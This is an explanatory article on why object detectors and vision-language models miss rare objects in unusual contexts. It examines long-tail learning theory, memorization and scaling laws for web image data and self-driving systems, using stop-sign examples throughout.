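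So size explains only a small part of the drop, at least when objects are sorted into three broad size groups. The objects may still differ in other ways, such as how much of them is hidden. Li and colleagues made a closer comparison by changing only how the objects were chosen. When they chose the present objects using GPT-5's guesses instead of at random, GPT-5's recall fell from 82% to 72% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 83% to 74%.

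That 9- or 10-point difference is a more believable estimate of the effect of context than the pilot's 40 points, and it is close to the 9 to 19 points that Bersch and colleagues measured with a different method. It could still be too high, because unexpected objects may also be less prominent in the photos, or too low, because some of the chosen objects fit their scenes fairly well. When the researchers checked 300 questions by hand, they rated only 169 as strongly incongruous and most of the rest as borderline.

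*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested Grounding DINO on street photos with computer-generated objects added at random places on the road. Whether the detector missed an object depended more on the object's position in the image than on its type. Even when every added object was a robot, the misses clustered in certain parts of the image. Someone who saw only one of those misses might wrongly assume that the detector missed the robot because robots are unusual in the street.

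### What fine-tuning gained

Li and colleagues also tried to correct the problem by training Qwen3-VL-8B further (fine-tuning) on 600 ORIC-style questions about photos that weren't in the benchmark. Half of the questions had the answer "yes". The model answered each question eight times, and each answer earned one point for being correct and one for following the required format. Training then made the model more likely to produce the answers that scored above the average of the eight.

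Macro F1 on ORIC-Bench rose from 79.6 to 82.8. Most of the improvement came from fewer reports of absent objects:

| Result on ORIC-Bench | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Present objects found | 74.6% | 75.9% |
| Absent objects correctly denied | 84.7% | 89.8% |

The first change is small enough to be chance, so fine-tuning did little to reduce missed objects, even though half of the training questions were about objects that were present but unexpected. The model became slightly more inclined to answer "no", which is safer on a benchmark but not when it is asked whether there is a stop sign ahead.

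Scores also rose from 87.5 to 90.5 on a 200-question sample from another benchmark, AMBER, but barely changed on a sample from HallusionBench, which includes visual illusions. The gain on AMBER suggests that the model learned more than patterns specific to ORIC's questions. But the researchers didn't train a comparison model on 600 ordinary questions, so it isn't clear whether the unusual combinations caused the gains.

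### Do people and models use context in the same way?

People can recognize objects in unexpected places, but they need more time, according to research that Rosenfeld and colleagues cite. People also use backgrounds, particularly when an object is blurred. Xiao and colleagues think that classifiers depend on backgrounds more than people do, because a person can recognize the main object in most ImageNet photos without the background.

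In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig showed two models a single object on a grey background and asked which of eight types of scene it came from. LLaVA 1.5-13B chose correctly 59% of the time and InternVL3.5-14B 53%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Like people, both models did better with large objects, objects that are common in a scene and objects that seldom appear elsewhere.

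When the models were asked to name the object, removing the background raised LLaVA's accuracy from 62% to 71% but lowered InternVL's from 91% to 76%. The test favours a model that uses the background, because the models chose from eight objects and each wrong option was typical of a different type of scene. A model that recognized a kitchen could pick the kitchen object with little information from the object itself. Using the background would help InternVL less if the object were out of place, which Vilas and colleagues didn't test.

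None of these studies reports people's accuracy on the unusual images used to test the models. Li and colleagues labeled 200 of ORIC-Bench's questions by hand, but they used the labels as a second answer key rather than to measure how well people do.

### Why a detector can ignore a billboard but miss a real sign

Detectors seem to pay too much attention to surroundings when they miss a real stop sign, and too little when they accept one printed on a billboard. Both can happen because detectors learn to use context in whatever way predicted the labels in training. Whether the scene was a junction or a motorway was a good predictor of the label for a faint red shape. A billboard's frame predicted very little about the label for a clear octagon with the word STOP if annotators had boxed printed signs as real ones, or if the training images contained hardly any printed signs.

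Visibility also matters. A stop sign on a billboard is often large and sharp. If its appearance favours "stop sign" by 100,000 to 1, a detector will accept it even where the prior odds are 1 to 1,000. The same detector will reject a real sign there if leaves or distance reduce the evidence to 20 to 1.

Xiao and colleagues showed that a model relies less on backgrounds when they don't help identify objects during training. They trained a classifier on images in which every object had a random background. Given only backgrounds, this classifier was right about 15% of the time, close to the 11% expected from guessing. On test images with random backgrounds, it was 17 percentage points more accurate than a classifier trained on the original photos.

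It was less accurate on the original photos, though, because it had lost a clue that is usually reliable. A stop sign detector trained this way would probably catch more signs in odd places but might miss more of the faint ones at ordinary junctions, where most stop signs are.

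## Why does a rare case teach a model so little?

Training minimizes the average loss, which is the model's error averaged over all the training examples. A kind of scene that makes up a fraction p of the examples contributes only p times its own average loss, so common scenes such as ordinary junctions dominate training.

Suppose a detector gives stop signs on billboards a score of 0.999, although the annotators left them unlabelled. The loss on each such image is −log 0.001, or about 6.9. If one image in a million shows such a billboard, these images add about 0.000007 to the average loss. If the other images have an average loss of 0.05, reducing that by 0.02% would lower the overall average more than correcting every billboard.

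A low average error can therefore hide a dangerous failure. In *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, give the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road. A model could fail every time it meets this scene and still have an acceptable mean time between failures. But if a car meets such a scene once every ten million kilometres, a fleet that drives that far each day will meet one about once a day. Engineers can give rare cases more weight in the loss, but they must first identify them.

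### How combinations multiply

Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a certain object, one in 1,000 shows a certain setting, and the two are unrelated. Ten million images would then contain about 10,000 examples of each, but only about ten of the pair. Adding a third unrelated condition, such as low sun in one image out of 100, reduces the expected number of images with all three to 0.1. Odd pairs, such as a stop sign on a motorway, are usually rarer than they would be if the object and setting were unrelated.

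The frequencies of many things roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common kind is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. If the objects and settings above each followed this law independently, about 80% of the million pairs would never appear in a million random sightings. The missing pairs would still make up about 12% of later sightings. After ten million sightings, the pairs still missing would make up about 2% of later ones. More data helps in this example, but new sightings become less and less likely to show a pair the model hasn't seen.

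*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the safety problems of self-driving cars to the rarity of dangerous events, combined with the many ways driving scenes can vary.

The right behaviour can also depend on a small detail of how objects are combined. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, compares two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the person is resting a hand on a fixed signpost, a car should stop, let the person cross, then drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Koopman argues that such combinations are, for practical purposes, endless.

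### How ordinary examples drown out rare ones

In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that when ordinary situations have more than one right answer, ordinary examples keep changing the network even after it has learned them. Rare cases then have less influence than they would if those changes stopped.

In one mathematical example, 90% of the training examples show nearly the same scene, each labeled at random with one of two equally good answers, much as a driver might be able to merge either left or right. The other 10% are many different rare cases, each with one correct label. The network learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the network's numbers slightly after each example or small batch.

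After T training steps, a rare case that appears with probability p at each step has come up about pT times. Its label never changes, so it always pushes the network in the same direction, and the total push, or signal, grows in proportion to pT.

The common scene produces noise. The best prediction for it is 50% for each label, but training pushes even a network that already predicts this towards "left" whenever the driver went left, and towards "right" whenever the driver went right. These pushes cancel only approximately and, like a random walk, typically leave a displacement that grows as √T. Only part of this displacement affects any one rare case. If each input is a list of d numbers, a push in a random direction has a component of about 1/√d along the direction that affects that case, so the noise is about √(T/d).

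The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td).

The network can learn the case reliably once this ratio reaches about 1, so T has to be at least about 1/(d p²). With d = 1,000, this gives:

| How often the case occurs | Training steps needed | Examples of the case in those steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 thousand | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 1 billion | 1,000 |
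| 1 in 10 million | 100 billion | 10,000 |

A case that is ten times rarer needs 100 times as many steps, and so ten times as many examples of the case. Changing the mix of the data therefore helps. If engineers make a one-in-a-million case ten times as common in the training set, the number of steps needed drops from a billion to ten million.

Noise is the bottleneck only for cases rarer than about 1 in d. At p = 1/d, the formula gives 1/p steps, which is about how many steps it takes for the case to appear once.

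### From one rare case to the whole tail

To work out how fast the total error falls, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the i-th most common case has a probability proportional to i^(−b), where b is greater than 1. This is a general form of Zipf's law. A smaller b means a heavier tail, with more of the total probability in rare cases.

Suppose the network has learned every case more common than the i-th and fails on the rest. Leaving out constant factors, the derivation has four steps:

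1. The remaining error ε is the total probability of the cases from i onwards, which is about i^(1−b).
2. Solving for i gives i ≈ ε^(−1/(b−1)).
3. The probability of the i-th case is then p ≈ i^(−b) ≈ ε^(b/(b−1)).
4. Putting this into T ≈ 1/(d p²) gives T ≈ 1/(d ε^(2b/(b−1))).

So the error falls as T^(−(b−1)/(2b)). For b = 2, the exponent is 1/4, so halving the error takes 2⁴, or 16, times as much data. For b = 1.25, the exponent is 0.1, so halving the error takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much. As b approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero and more data barely reduces the error.

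### Does this apply to stop signs?

The noise in this argument comes from common examples with two valid labels. That fits a system that learns to drive by imitating people, because people make different choices on the same road, but it fits a sign detector less well. A clear stop sign on a post has one right label, and once the detector gives it a score near 1, the updates from such images almost vanish. Annotators do disagree about blurred signs and may label billboards inconsistently, but this ambiguity probably affects far less than 90% of the images.

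The effect of the tail can be separated from the effect of ambiguous labels. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studies a learner that simply stores each example with its label and fails only on kinds it has never seen. After n examples it knows most kinds with a probability above 1/n, and its error falls as n^(−(b−1)/b). That exponent is twice as large as Mobileye's:

| Tail | Learner | Exponent | Extra data for 100 times less error |
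|---|---|---|---|
| b = 2 | SGD with ambiguous common examples | 0.25 | 100 million times |
| b = 2 | Hutter's learner | 0.5 | 10,000 times |
| b = 1.25 | SGD with ambiguous common examples | 0.1 | 10²⁰ times |
| b = 1.25 | Hutter's learner | 0.2 | 10 billion times |

A heavy tail slows learning even without ambiguity, but much less than Mobileye's figures suggest. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also call their result an information-theoretic limit, which seems wrong. In their example, each rare case has a fixed label, so Hutter's learner would need to see it only once. For a one-in-a-million case, that takes about a million examples rather than a billion. The data contain the information, but SGD is slow to extract it.

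Their labels for rare cases are also random, so learning one case doesn't help with the next. Real rare cases have more in common. Learning to find stop signs behind leaves probably helps a detector find them behind a lamp post. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) recounts earlier research on data built from shared rules, which found that error drops sharply once a network has enough examples to infer those rules. Such a network doesn't have to learn every case separately. The 2025 paper itself finds that if the rules also have a heavy tail, classification error again falls gradually, as a power of the number of examples.

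Similarity between cases can also cause errors, because learning from real stop signs makes a detector more likely to mistake a picture of one on a billboard for a real sign. Neither Mobileye's example nor Hutter's includes this kind of interference.

The training method matters too. The Mobileye analysis covers plain SGD, but many large networks train with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each number in the network. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods. One experiment added about 10,000 new classes of five images each to a set of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images in each of ten classes. Plain gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, which made up half of the data, while Adam made progress on both the rare and the common classes.

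Their explanation is that under gradient descent, rarer classes change the model less, but Adam largely cancels this effect by rescaling the updates. The gap appeared even when every update used the whole dataset, so it doesn't depend on the random noise in Mobileye's argument, which Adam may not remove. Kunstner and colleagues measured how well the networks fitted their training images, but a good fit doesn't show that a network would recognize new examples of a rare class.

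### Checking the claim about Chinchilla

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua support their theory with a scaling law, a formula fitted to measurements of how error falls as data, model size or computation grows. They say the law for the language model Chinchilla has an exponent below 0.1 for data. With an exponent of 0.1, reducing the error from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ would take 10²⁰ times as much data.

The Chinchilla paper reports a different number. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the loss as

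L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The exponent for data is 0.28. A separate fit to a different collection of text, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), gives about 0.35 for both exponents. At 0.28, reducing the data term a hundredfold takes about 14 million times as much data. That is still impractical, but it is over a trillion times less than 10²⁰.

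The lower figure may come from earlier research. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the exponents Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 belong to a different formula and can't be compared directly with Chinchilla's. Another possible source is the constant 1.69, which represents the unpredictability of text. For a very large model, the formula gives a total loss of 2.93 at a billion tokens and 1.87 at a trillion. Over that range the total falls roughly as D^(−0.065), an exponent smaller than 0.1 in size. But the total can't fall below 1.69 however much data is added, so this exponent can't be used to calculate how much data a hundredfold improvement would take.

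None of these numbers should be extrapolated far. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula becomes less accurate the further its predictions go beyond the training runs used to fit it. The formula also describes models trained on text, so measured scaling laws for vision and driving are more relevant to cars.

The corrected exponent may still fit the theory. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call b = 2 a moderate tail like that of natural language and predict an exponent of 0.25 for it, which is close to 0.28. But according to Kunstner and colleagues, word frequencies are usually assumed to be proportional to 1/k, which means b = 1 and a predicted exponent of zero. Because the theory can match almost any exponent with a suitable choice of b, matching one gives it little support. Neither Mobileye post measures b for driving scenes.

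Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it sells an alternative to learning everything from more driving data. *Driving The Long Tail*, published the same day as the derivation, promotes Meteor, Mobileye's in-house tool for finding a model's failures. That doesn't make the mathematics wrong, and the two authors say that end-to-end learning could still work. But the claim that scaling is hopelessly slow depends on the exponent of 0.1, and they chose b = 1.25 to get that exponent.

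### Learning from a single example

If a rare case appears only once or twice in a dataset, a model has to learn it from those examples or not at all. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why learning from so few examples requires memorization. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. For stop signs, these might be signs on posts, signs behind leaves and signs held by crossing guards. A model may do badly on a subpopulation until it has seen an example from it.

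Feldman says a model has memorized an example's label if it is much more likely to get the label right when trained with the example than without it. Such a model couldn't have worked out the label from the rest of the data.

Suppose a dataset has n examples and one of them is the only one of its kind. That kind may occur with a frequency of around 1/n in the wider population, so more examples will probably turn up later and the label is worth memorizing. Or it may be much rarer and hardly ever recur, so memorizing the label is of little use. A model can't tell these cases apart from a single example, so to memorize the useful labels it has to memorize the useless ones as well.

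In a numerical example, Feldman draws 50,000 samples from 50,000 possible kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the samples are the only one of their kind. A model that doesn't fit these samples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible, a large increase when the best possible is about 15%.

Real networks memorize. Feldman cites an experiment in which networks learned more than 90% of ImageNet's labels after researchers had randomized them all. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) lists later studies of images and text that support his account, but adds that it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets.

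Feldman's theory implies that if a training set contains one billboard with a stop sign and the annotator labelled it as a real sign, a good learner should memorize that mistake too, because nothing else in the data contradicts it. Feldman also concludes that limiting memorization, for example by compressing a model, harms rare groups more than common ones. Shrinking a network to run on a car's computer could therefore reduce its accuracy on odd scenes while barely changing its average accuracy.

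It is also hard to predict how far one memorized example will help, because Feldman's subpopulations depend on the features the network has learned and may not match human categories. One picture of a stop sign on a white T-shirt might teach the network about all printed clothing, or only about white T-shirts. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) raises the more hopeful possibility that a network can handle combinations it hasn't seen by putting together rare examples it has memorized.

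### Why surprises may keep coming

Koopman reaches a similar problem from road testing, without any theory of how networks learn. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and a company that tests it for a billion miles and fixes every problem it finds. The outcome depends on how many kinds of surprise there are:

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
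|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once every | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | all, about ten times each | about 1% |
| Miles per surprise after the fixes | very many, if all the fixes work | 1.01 million |

In the second case, a billion miles of testing makes the car only 1% better. Koopman concluded in his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving, finding failures and fixing them. He now thinks that the industry is unlikely to solve the problem in the foreseeable future, and that robotaxis will need remote human assistants for a long time.

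In the table, every kind of surprise is equally common, and fixing one doesn't help with any other. In practice, the most common kinds turn up first, so early fixes help more than later ones, and a good fix may cover several related kinds. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one of his slides.

Companies could learn something about how heavy the tail is from their own records. In both columns, the billion miles produce about 1,000 surprises. If there are 100 kinds, nearly all the surprises after the first hundred or so are repeats, but if there are 100,000 kinds, only about five of the 1,000 are. A company that keeps meeting new problems long after fixing the common ones is probably closer to the second column, even if its cars have driven very far.

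## How is data scale argued to help, and what do experiments show?

A company whose cars keep encountering unfamiliar situations can write a fix for each one, or it can train a larger model on more data and hope that it handles more of them correctly. The best-known argument for relying on scale is by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton argues that researchers like to build their own knowledge of a problem into a program because this helps in the short term, but methods that can use more computation eventually perform better because computation keeps getting cheaper. Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, gives chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples.

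Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, applies this lesson to driving. Tesla used to have separate modules for tasks such as detecting objects, predicting their movements and planning a path. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Elluswamy said modules were easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Tesla replaced them with an end-to-end system, in which one network learns to turn camera images into driving commands. KOCPC's *How does Tesla achieve full self-driving?* (2025) reports that he focused on the scale of the data in a conference talk about this approach.

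In a version of his remarks republished by the investment platform Futu, Elluswamy argues that an end-to-end network is easy to scale to long-tail problems and follows the bitter lesson. He gives the example of a car that must either drive through a large puddle or move into the oncoming lane. It would be hard to write a rule for how large the puddle must be before the car should change lanes, but recordings of human drivers show how people make that choice.

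Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use the term "scaling hypothesis" for the view that engineers should avoid hand-designed interfaces, adapt a general vision-language model to driving, and keep adding data and computation. They doubt that this will be enough.

For rare objects and unusual contexts, the argument has four steps:

1. A larger dataset covers more cases, so fewer scenes on the road are new to the model.
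2. Varied data breaks accidental links between an object and its background. If the training images also show stop signs in car parks and workshops, a junction becomes a weaker clue and the network has to rely more on the sign itself.
3. What a network learns from common things transfers to rare ones. Features that help it find a cyclist behind leaves may also help it find a stop sign there.
4. Images and text from the web bring knowledge that no driving log holds. A car may never pass anyone in a stop-sign T-shirt, but a shop's website may show that shirt with a caption calling it a shirt.

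### Three things people call "more data"

A company can enlarge a dataset in several ways, and they have very different effects on rare cases. Suppose it starts with 10 million street images, ten of which show a stop sign on a billboard. With invented but plausible numbers, its options look like this:

| What the company does | Total images | Stop signs on billboards | Per million images |
|---|---|---|---|
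| Nothing | 10 million | 10 | 1 |
| Collects ten times as much of the same mixture | 100 million | 100 | 1 |
| Widens the mixture with 10 million varied web photos | 20 million | 110 | 5.5 |
| Changes the mixture on purpose by adding 990 such billboards | 10 million | 1,000 | 100 |

The cheapest option gives the most examples, but it only works if the company already knows that billboards cause trouble. Proponents of scaling hope that a model will also handle problems nobody has thought of. That requires either more data from the same mixture or a wider mixture.

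None of these options corrects the labels, so if annotators box pictures of signs as real signs, extra billboards only reinforce the mistake.

### Does varied data loosen the link with the background?

The best evidence that a wider mixture of training data helps comes from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images with text from the web, and it lost much less accuracy on unusual photos than earlier classifiers did. The cause could have been the size of the dataset, the variety of the images, the use of language or the training method. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested these explanations separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022).

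A model that does better on ordinary photos usually does better on unusual ones too, so they needed a measure that allows for this. They fitted a curve β to models trained on ImageNet, which predicts a model's accuracy on an unusual test from its accuracy on ImageNet. The effective robustness of a model f is how far it beats that prediction:

ρ(f) = accuracy on the unusual test − β(accuracy on ImageNet).

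Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photos collected in a similar way, while CLIP loses about 6. If a typical model scores 75% on ImageNet and 63% on ImageNetV2, a CLIP model that also scores 75% on ImageNet would score about 69% on ImageNetV2. This 6-point advantage over a typical model with the same ImageNet score is called effective robustness.

Dataset size alone doesn't explain the gain. In earlier studies that Fang and colleagues cite, training on a random subset of a dataset lowered accuracy on both ordinary and unusual tests but left effective robustness unchanged. More data from the same mixture therefore helps on unusual photos, but only about as much as expected from the improvement on ordinary photos.

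Training on language doesn't explain the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP either. Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photos, then trained one model on the photos with this text and another on the same photos with ordinary class labels. The two models showed roughly the same relationship between accuracy on standard test images and accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images, and neither was nearly as robust as CLIP.

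They then kept a varied set of images and removed most of the language. A network learned features from about 15 million Flickr photos without seeing any captions. The researchers labelled 1.7 million of the photos by searching the captions for class names, and trained the network further on those labels. They compared it with a CLIP model trained on all the photos and captions:

| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on unusual tests |
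|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then simple labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The second model was almost as accurate, and its effective robustness was similar. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its more diverse training images. They didn't measure diversity or increase it in steps, though, so it isn't clear which property of the images matters. The web photos might help because they vary more in background, or because they vary more in lighting, angle and style.

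One of the unusual tests was ObjectNet, where backgrounds and viewpoints vary at random, so the result supports the idea that varied data weakens the association between objects and their usual backgrounds. But the association doesn't disappear. GPT-5 still missed more objects on ORIC when they were unexpected, although it presumably learned from far more varied images than CLIP did.

This kind of robustness can even be harmful when a model sees a picture of a sign. Two of the tests consist of sketches and artistic versions of objects, and a model is correct if it names the object shown. A model that does well on them has learned to treat a drawing of an object as the object itself. That is useful for searching a photo library, but it also makes a car mistakenly brake for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard.

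### What happens to concepts that seldom appear?

Fang and colleagues averaged over many classes, which could hide poor results on rare ones. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues examined how a model's accuracy on a concept depends on how often the concept appears in training. They collected 4,029 concepts, mostly objects such as goldfish, from 27 tests and counted them in five web datasets with 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs each. For the main results, they counted a pair only if its caption contained the words for the concept and image-tagging software also found the concept in the picture.

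They compared these counts with the results of ten CLIP models and 24 models that generate images. For CLIP, accuracy on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its count n:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀ n.

Each tenfold increase in the number of examples therefore adds the same number of percentage points, b. Suppose b is 8 and a dataset of 400 million pairs contains a million pictures of a common object. If the model recognizes that object 70% of the time, then an object that is 1,000 times rarer, with 1,000 pictures, gets 70 − 3 × 8 = 46%. The formula then gives these results for the rare object:

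| What is in the dataset | Total pairs | Pictures of the rare object | Accuracy on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original mixture | 400 million | 1,000 | 46% |
| Ten times as much of the same mixture | 4 billion | 10,000 | 54% |
| 1,000 times as much of the same mixture | 400 billion | 1 million | 70% |
| The original plus 999,000 pictures of the rare object | 401 million | 1 million | 70% |

With 1,000 times as much data, the common object would reach 94%, and the rare one would still be 24 points behind. Adding only pictures of the rare object would close the gap while enlarging the dataset by just 0.25%. This assumes that someone can find 999,000 suitable pictures that vary as much as those already in the dataset.

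The formula also comes from comparing different concepts in the same dataset. Using it to predict the effect of more data assumes that frequency causes the difference in accuracy, but rare concepts might be harder to recognize for other reasons. The wormsnake, for example, is rare in the datasets and also looks like other snakes.

Two checks reduce this concern. The trend remained when Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million computer-generated pairs with deliberately different concept frequencies.

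More than two thirds of the concepts appeared at almost negligible rates in the datasets. Their frequencies were also similar across datasets, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, even though different teams had collected and filtered the data in different ways. Adding a second web dataset to the first may therefore mostly add examples of concepts that were already common, and few of the rare ones.

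### Do skills transfer from common things to rare ones?

Udandarao and colleagues found that accuracy depends on how often a concept appeared in the training data, which shows that models don't transfer everything they learn from common objects to rare ones. Another of their results shows that models do transfer some of it.

The "Let It Wag!" test covers 290 of the least frequent concepts, such as eggnog and the tropical kingbird, with about 130,000 images checked by hand. All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. But among the higher-capacity models, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap was smaller for better models.

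This still compares finished models, which may differ in both size and training data. Fang and colleagues have more direct evidence. Their network learned general features from 15 million unlabelled photos and needed labels for only about a ninth of them. A network trained from scratch on just the labelled photos was much less accurate.

Both results are about recognizing single objects. Transfer should help a detector find a stop sign that is hidden, tilted or dirty, because leaves and dirt look much the same on other objects. Transfer is less likely to help with a clear stop sign on a T-shirt, because the detector already recognizes the sign but has to learn that the shirt changes what the sign means.

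### What did 100 billion image-text pairs add?

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) collected 100 billion pairs of web images and text at Google DeepMind for *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They compared training on the full set with training on random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion pairs, so the mix of data was the same in each case.

Each model processed 100 billion examples, so a model with the smallest dataset saw each pair about 100 times, and a model with the largest saw each pair once. This comparison separates the benefit of new images from that of longer training. Something that appears in one image out of 100 million would have about ten different examples in the smallest dataset and 1,000 in the largest.

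The error rates for their largest model, in percent, show where the extra data helped:

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming ImageNet objects | 29.6 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| Matching COCO photos to captions | 48.6 | 42.0 | 42.5 |
| Naming household items from around the world | 50.0 | 48.6 | 47.4 |
| Naming landmarks | 48.1 | 40.1 | 38.8 |
| Guessing where photos of household items come from | 64.6 | 59.1 | 53.7 |

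Going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference on standard tests such as ImageNet and COCO, but it significantly improved results on the tests of cultural diversity, which include the last three rows. Performance also improved more for languages that are rare on the web than for common ones. Telugu, for example, benefited a lot, although it makes up less than 0.04% of the data.

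Wang and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that very large datasets help with the long tail, even when standard benchmarks stop improving. But the largest gain in the table is in guessing which country a photo comes from. Recognizing an odd stop sign is more like naming an object, and on the two tests of naming objects and landmarks from around the world, the last tenfold increase in data lowered the error by only a little over one point.

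The researchers also found no consistent improvement from larger datasets when they built their image models into PaliGemma, a vision-language model that writes answers. The average score over a range of tasks was 73.6 with the smallest dataset, 72.7 with the middle one and 73.9 with the largest.

The web contains many rare combinations of objects and contexts. One that appears ten times in ten million images would appear about 100,000 times in a hundred billion. Whether a model learns anything useful from these images depends partly on their captions. Udandarao and colleagues found that in 5–36% of the image-caption pairs in their datasets, the image and caption shared none of the tracked concepts. A photo of the school-bus billboard might have a caption about a safety campaign that never mentions the stop sign. Even a good caption seldom indicates whether a driver should stop.

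Filtering web data for quality can leave fewer rare examples. Wang and colleagues used CLIP to select 5 billion image-text pairs in which the text matched the image well. A model trained on these pairs did better on standard tests but worse on tests of cultural diversity. Such a filter might also remove odd street scenes if it gives low scores to unusual-looking images, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that.

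### What do scaling laws for driving measure?

Web photos are very different from a car's camera images, so several companies have measured how driving improves with more data. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used up to 8,192 hours from NVIDIA. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study with the carmaker Li Auto, used about 30,000 hours. In all three, the models learned by imitating human drivers.

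| Study | What the model received | What the main test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Baniodeh and colleagues (Waymo) | positions and speeds of road users, a map of the road, the state of traffic lights | how well it predicted the movements of cars, cyclists and pedestrians |
| Naumann and colleagues (NVIDIA) | images from one or three cameras, the car's own motion, the next turn or lane change | distance from where the human driver went in the next 3 seconds |
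| Zheng and colleagues (Li Auto) | images from seven cameras, lidar, the route, the state of traffic lights | distance from where the human driver went in the next 6 seconds |

None of the three measures how well a model recognizes signs. Waymo's model received no images. Other software had already found the traffic lights and supplied their state, so the model itself couldn't have mistaken the moon for one.

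Rare mistakes also barely change the average distance from the human driver's path. If a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes moderately, at 3 metres per second squared, for a stop sign on a billboard, after three seconds it is about 13.5 m behind where a human driver would be. If this happens in one test scene out of a million, it adds about 0.01 mm to the average error, which was about 0.9 m for NVIDIA.

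Average error can hide improvements even on ordinary manoeuvres, such as turns and lane changes. About 92% of NVIDIA's data shows a car keeping to its lane. Adding two side cameras left the overall error about the same, but in a test with 512 hours of data it lowered the error on turns and lane changes by 4–5%.

The size of a driving dataset gives some idea of how many kinds of rare situation it contains. Suppose again that a car meets each kind once every ten million kilometres. The Waymo data spans 5.6 million miles, or about 9 million km, so it would contain around 59% of the kinds. The NVIDIA data spans about 400,000 km and would contain around 4%. A fleet that drives a billion kilometres would meet each kind about 100 times. A company with a very large fleet can therefore realistically aim to cover these situations, as long as it can recognize and keep the right few seconds of video.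 Even a billion kilometres would miss most kinds that are 1,000 times rarer.

### How much does more driving data help?

At Waymo, Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models of different sizes. Prediction error fell as a power of the computation used, much as it does for language models. Their fitted exponents imply that the best use of ten times as much computation is to make the model about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples.

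The best driving model was about 50 times smaller than a language model trained with the same amount of computation, so it used far more data for its size. The researchers suggest that models may need this much data to learn less common kinds of driving, because most of the data shows things like driving straight. They also suggest that driving takes less stored knowledge than language. That would be a reason to expect less from web data, but it is a hypothesis, and their model didn't have to recognize anything in an image.

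At NVIDIA, Naumann and colleagues measured how the error falls with more hours of data. For a small network with one camera, they fitted the error in the predicted position after three seconds as

error = 0.543 + 1.358 × h^(−0.396),

where h is the number of hours and the error is scaled to be about 1 at 16 hours. At 8,192 hours it is about 0.58, which is 42% lower. But most of what remains is the constant 0.543. According to the formula, no amount of further data could lower this network's error by more than about 7%. The researchers give these estimates for what the next few percent would cost:

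| Reduction in error | Additional driving needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 hours |
| 3% | about 29,000 hours |
| 5% | about 273,000 hours |

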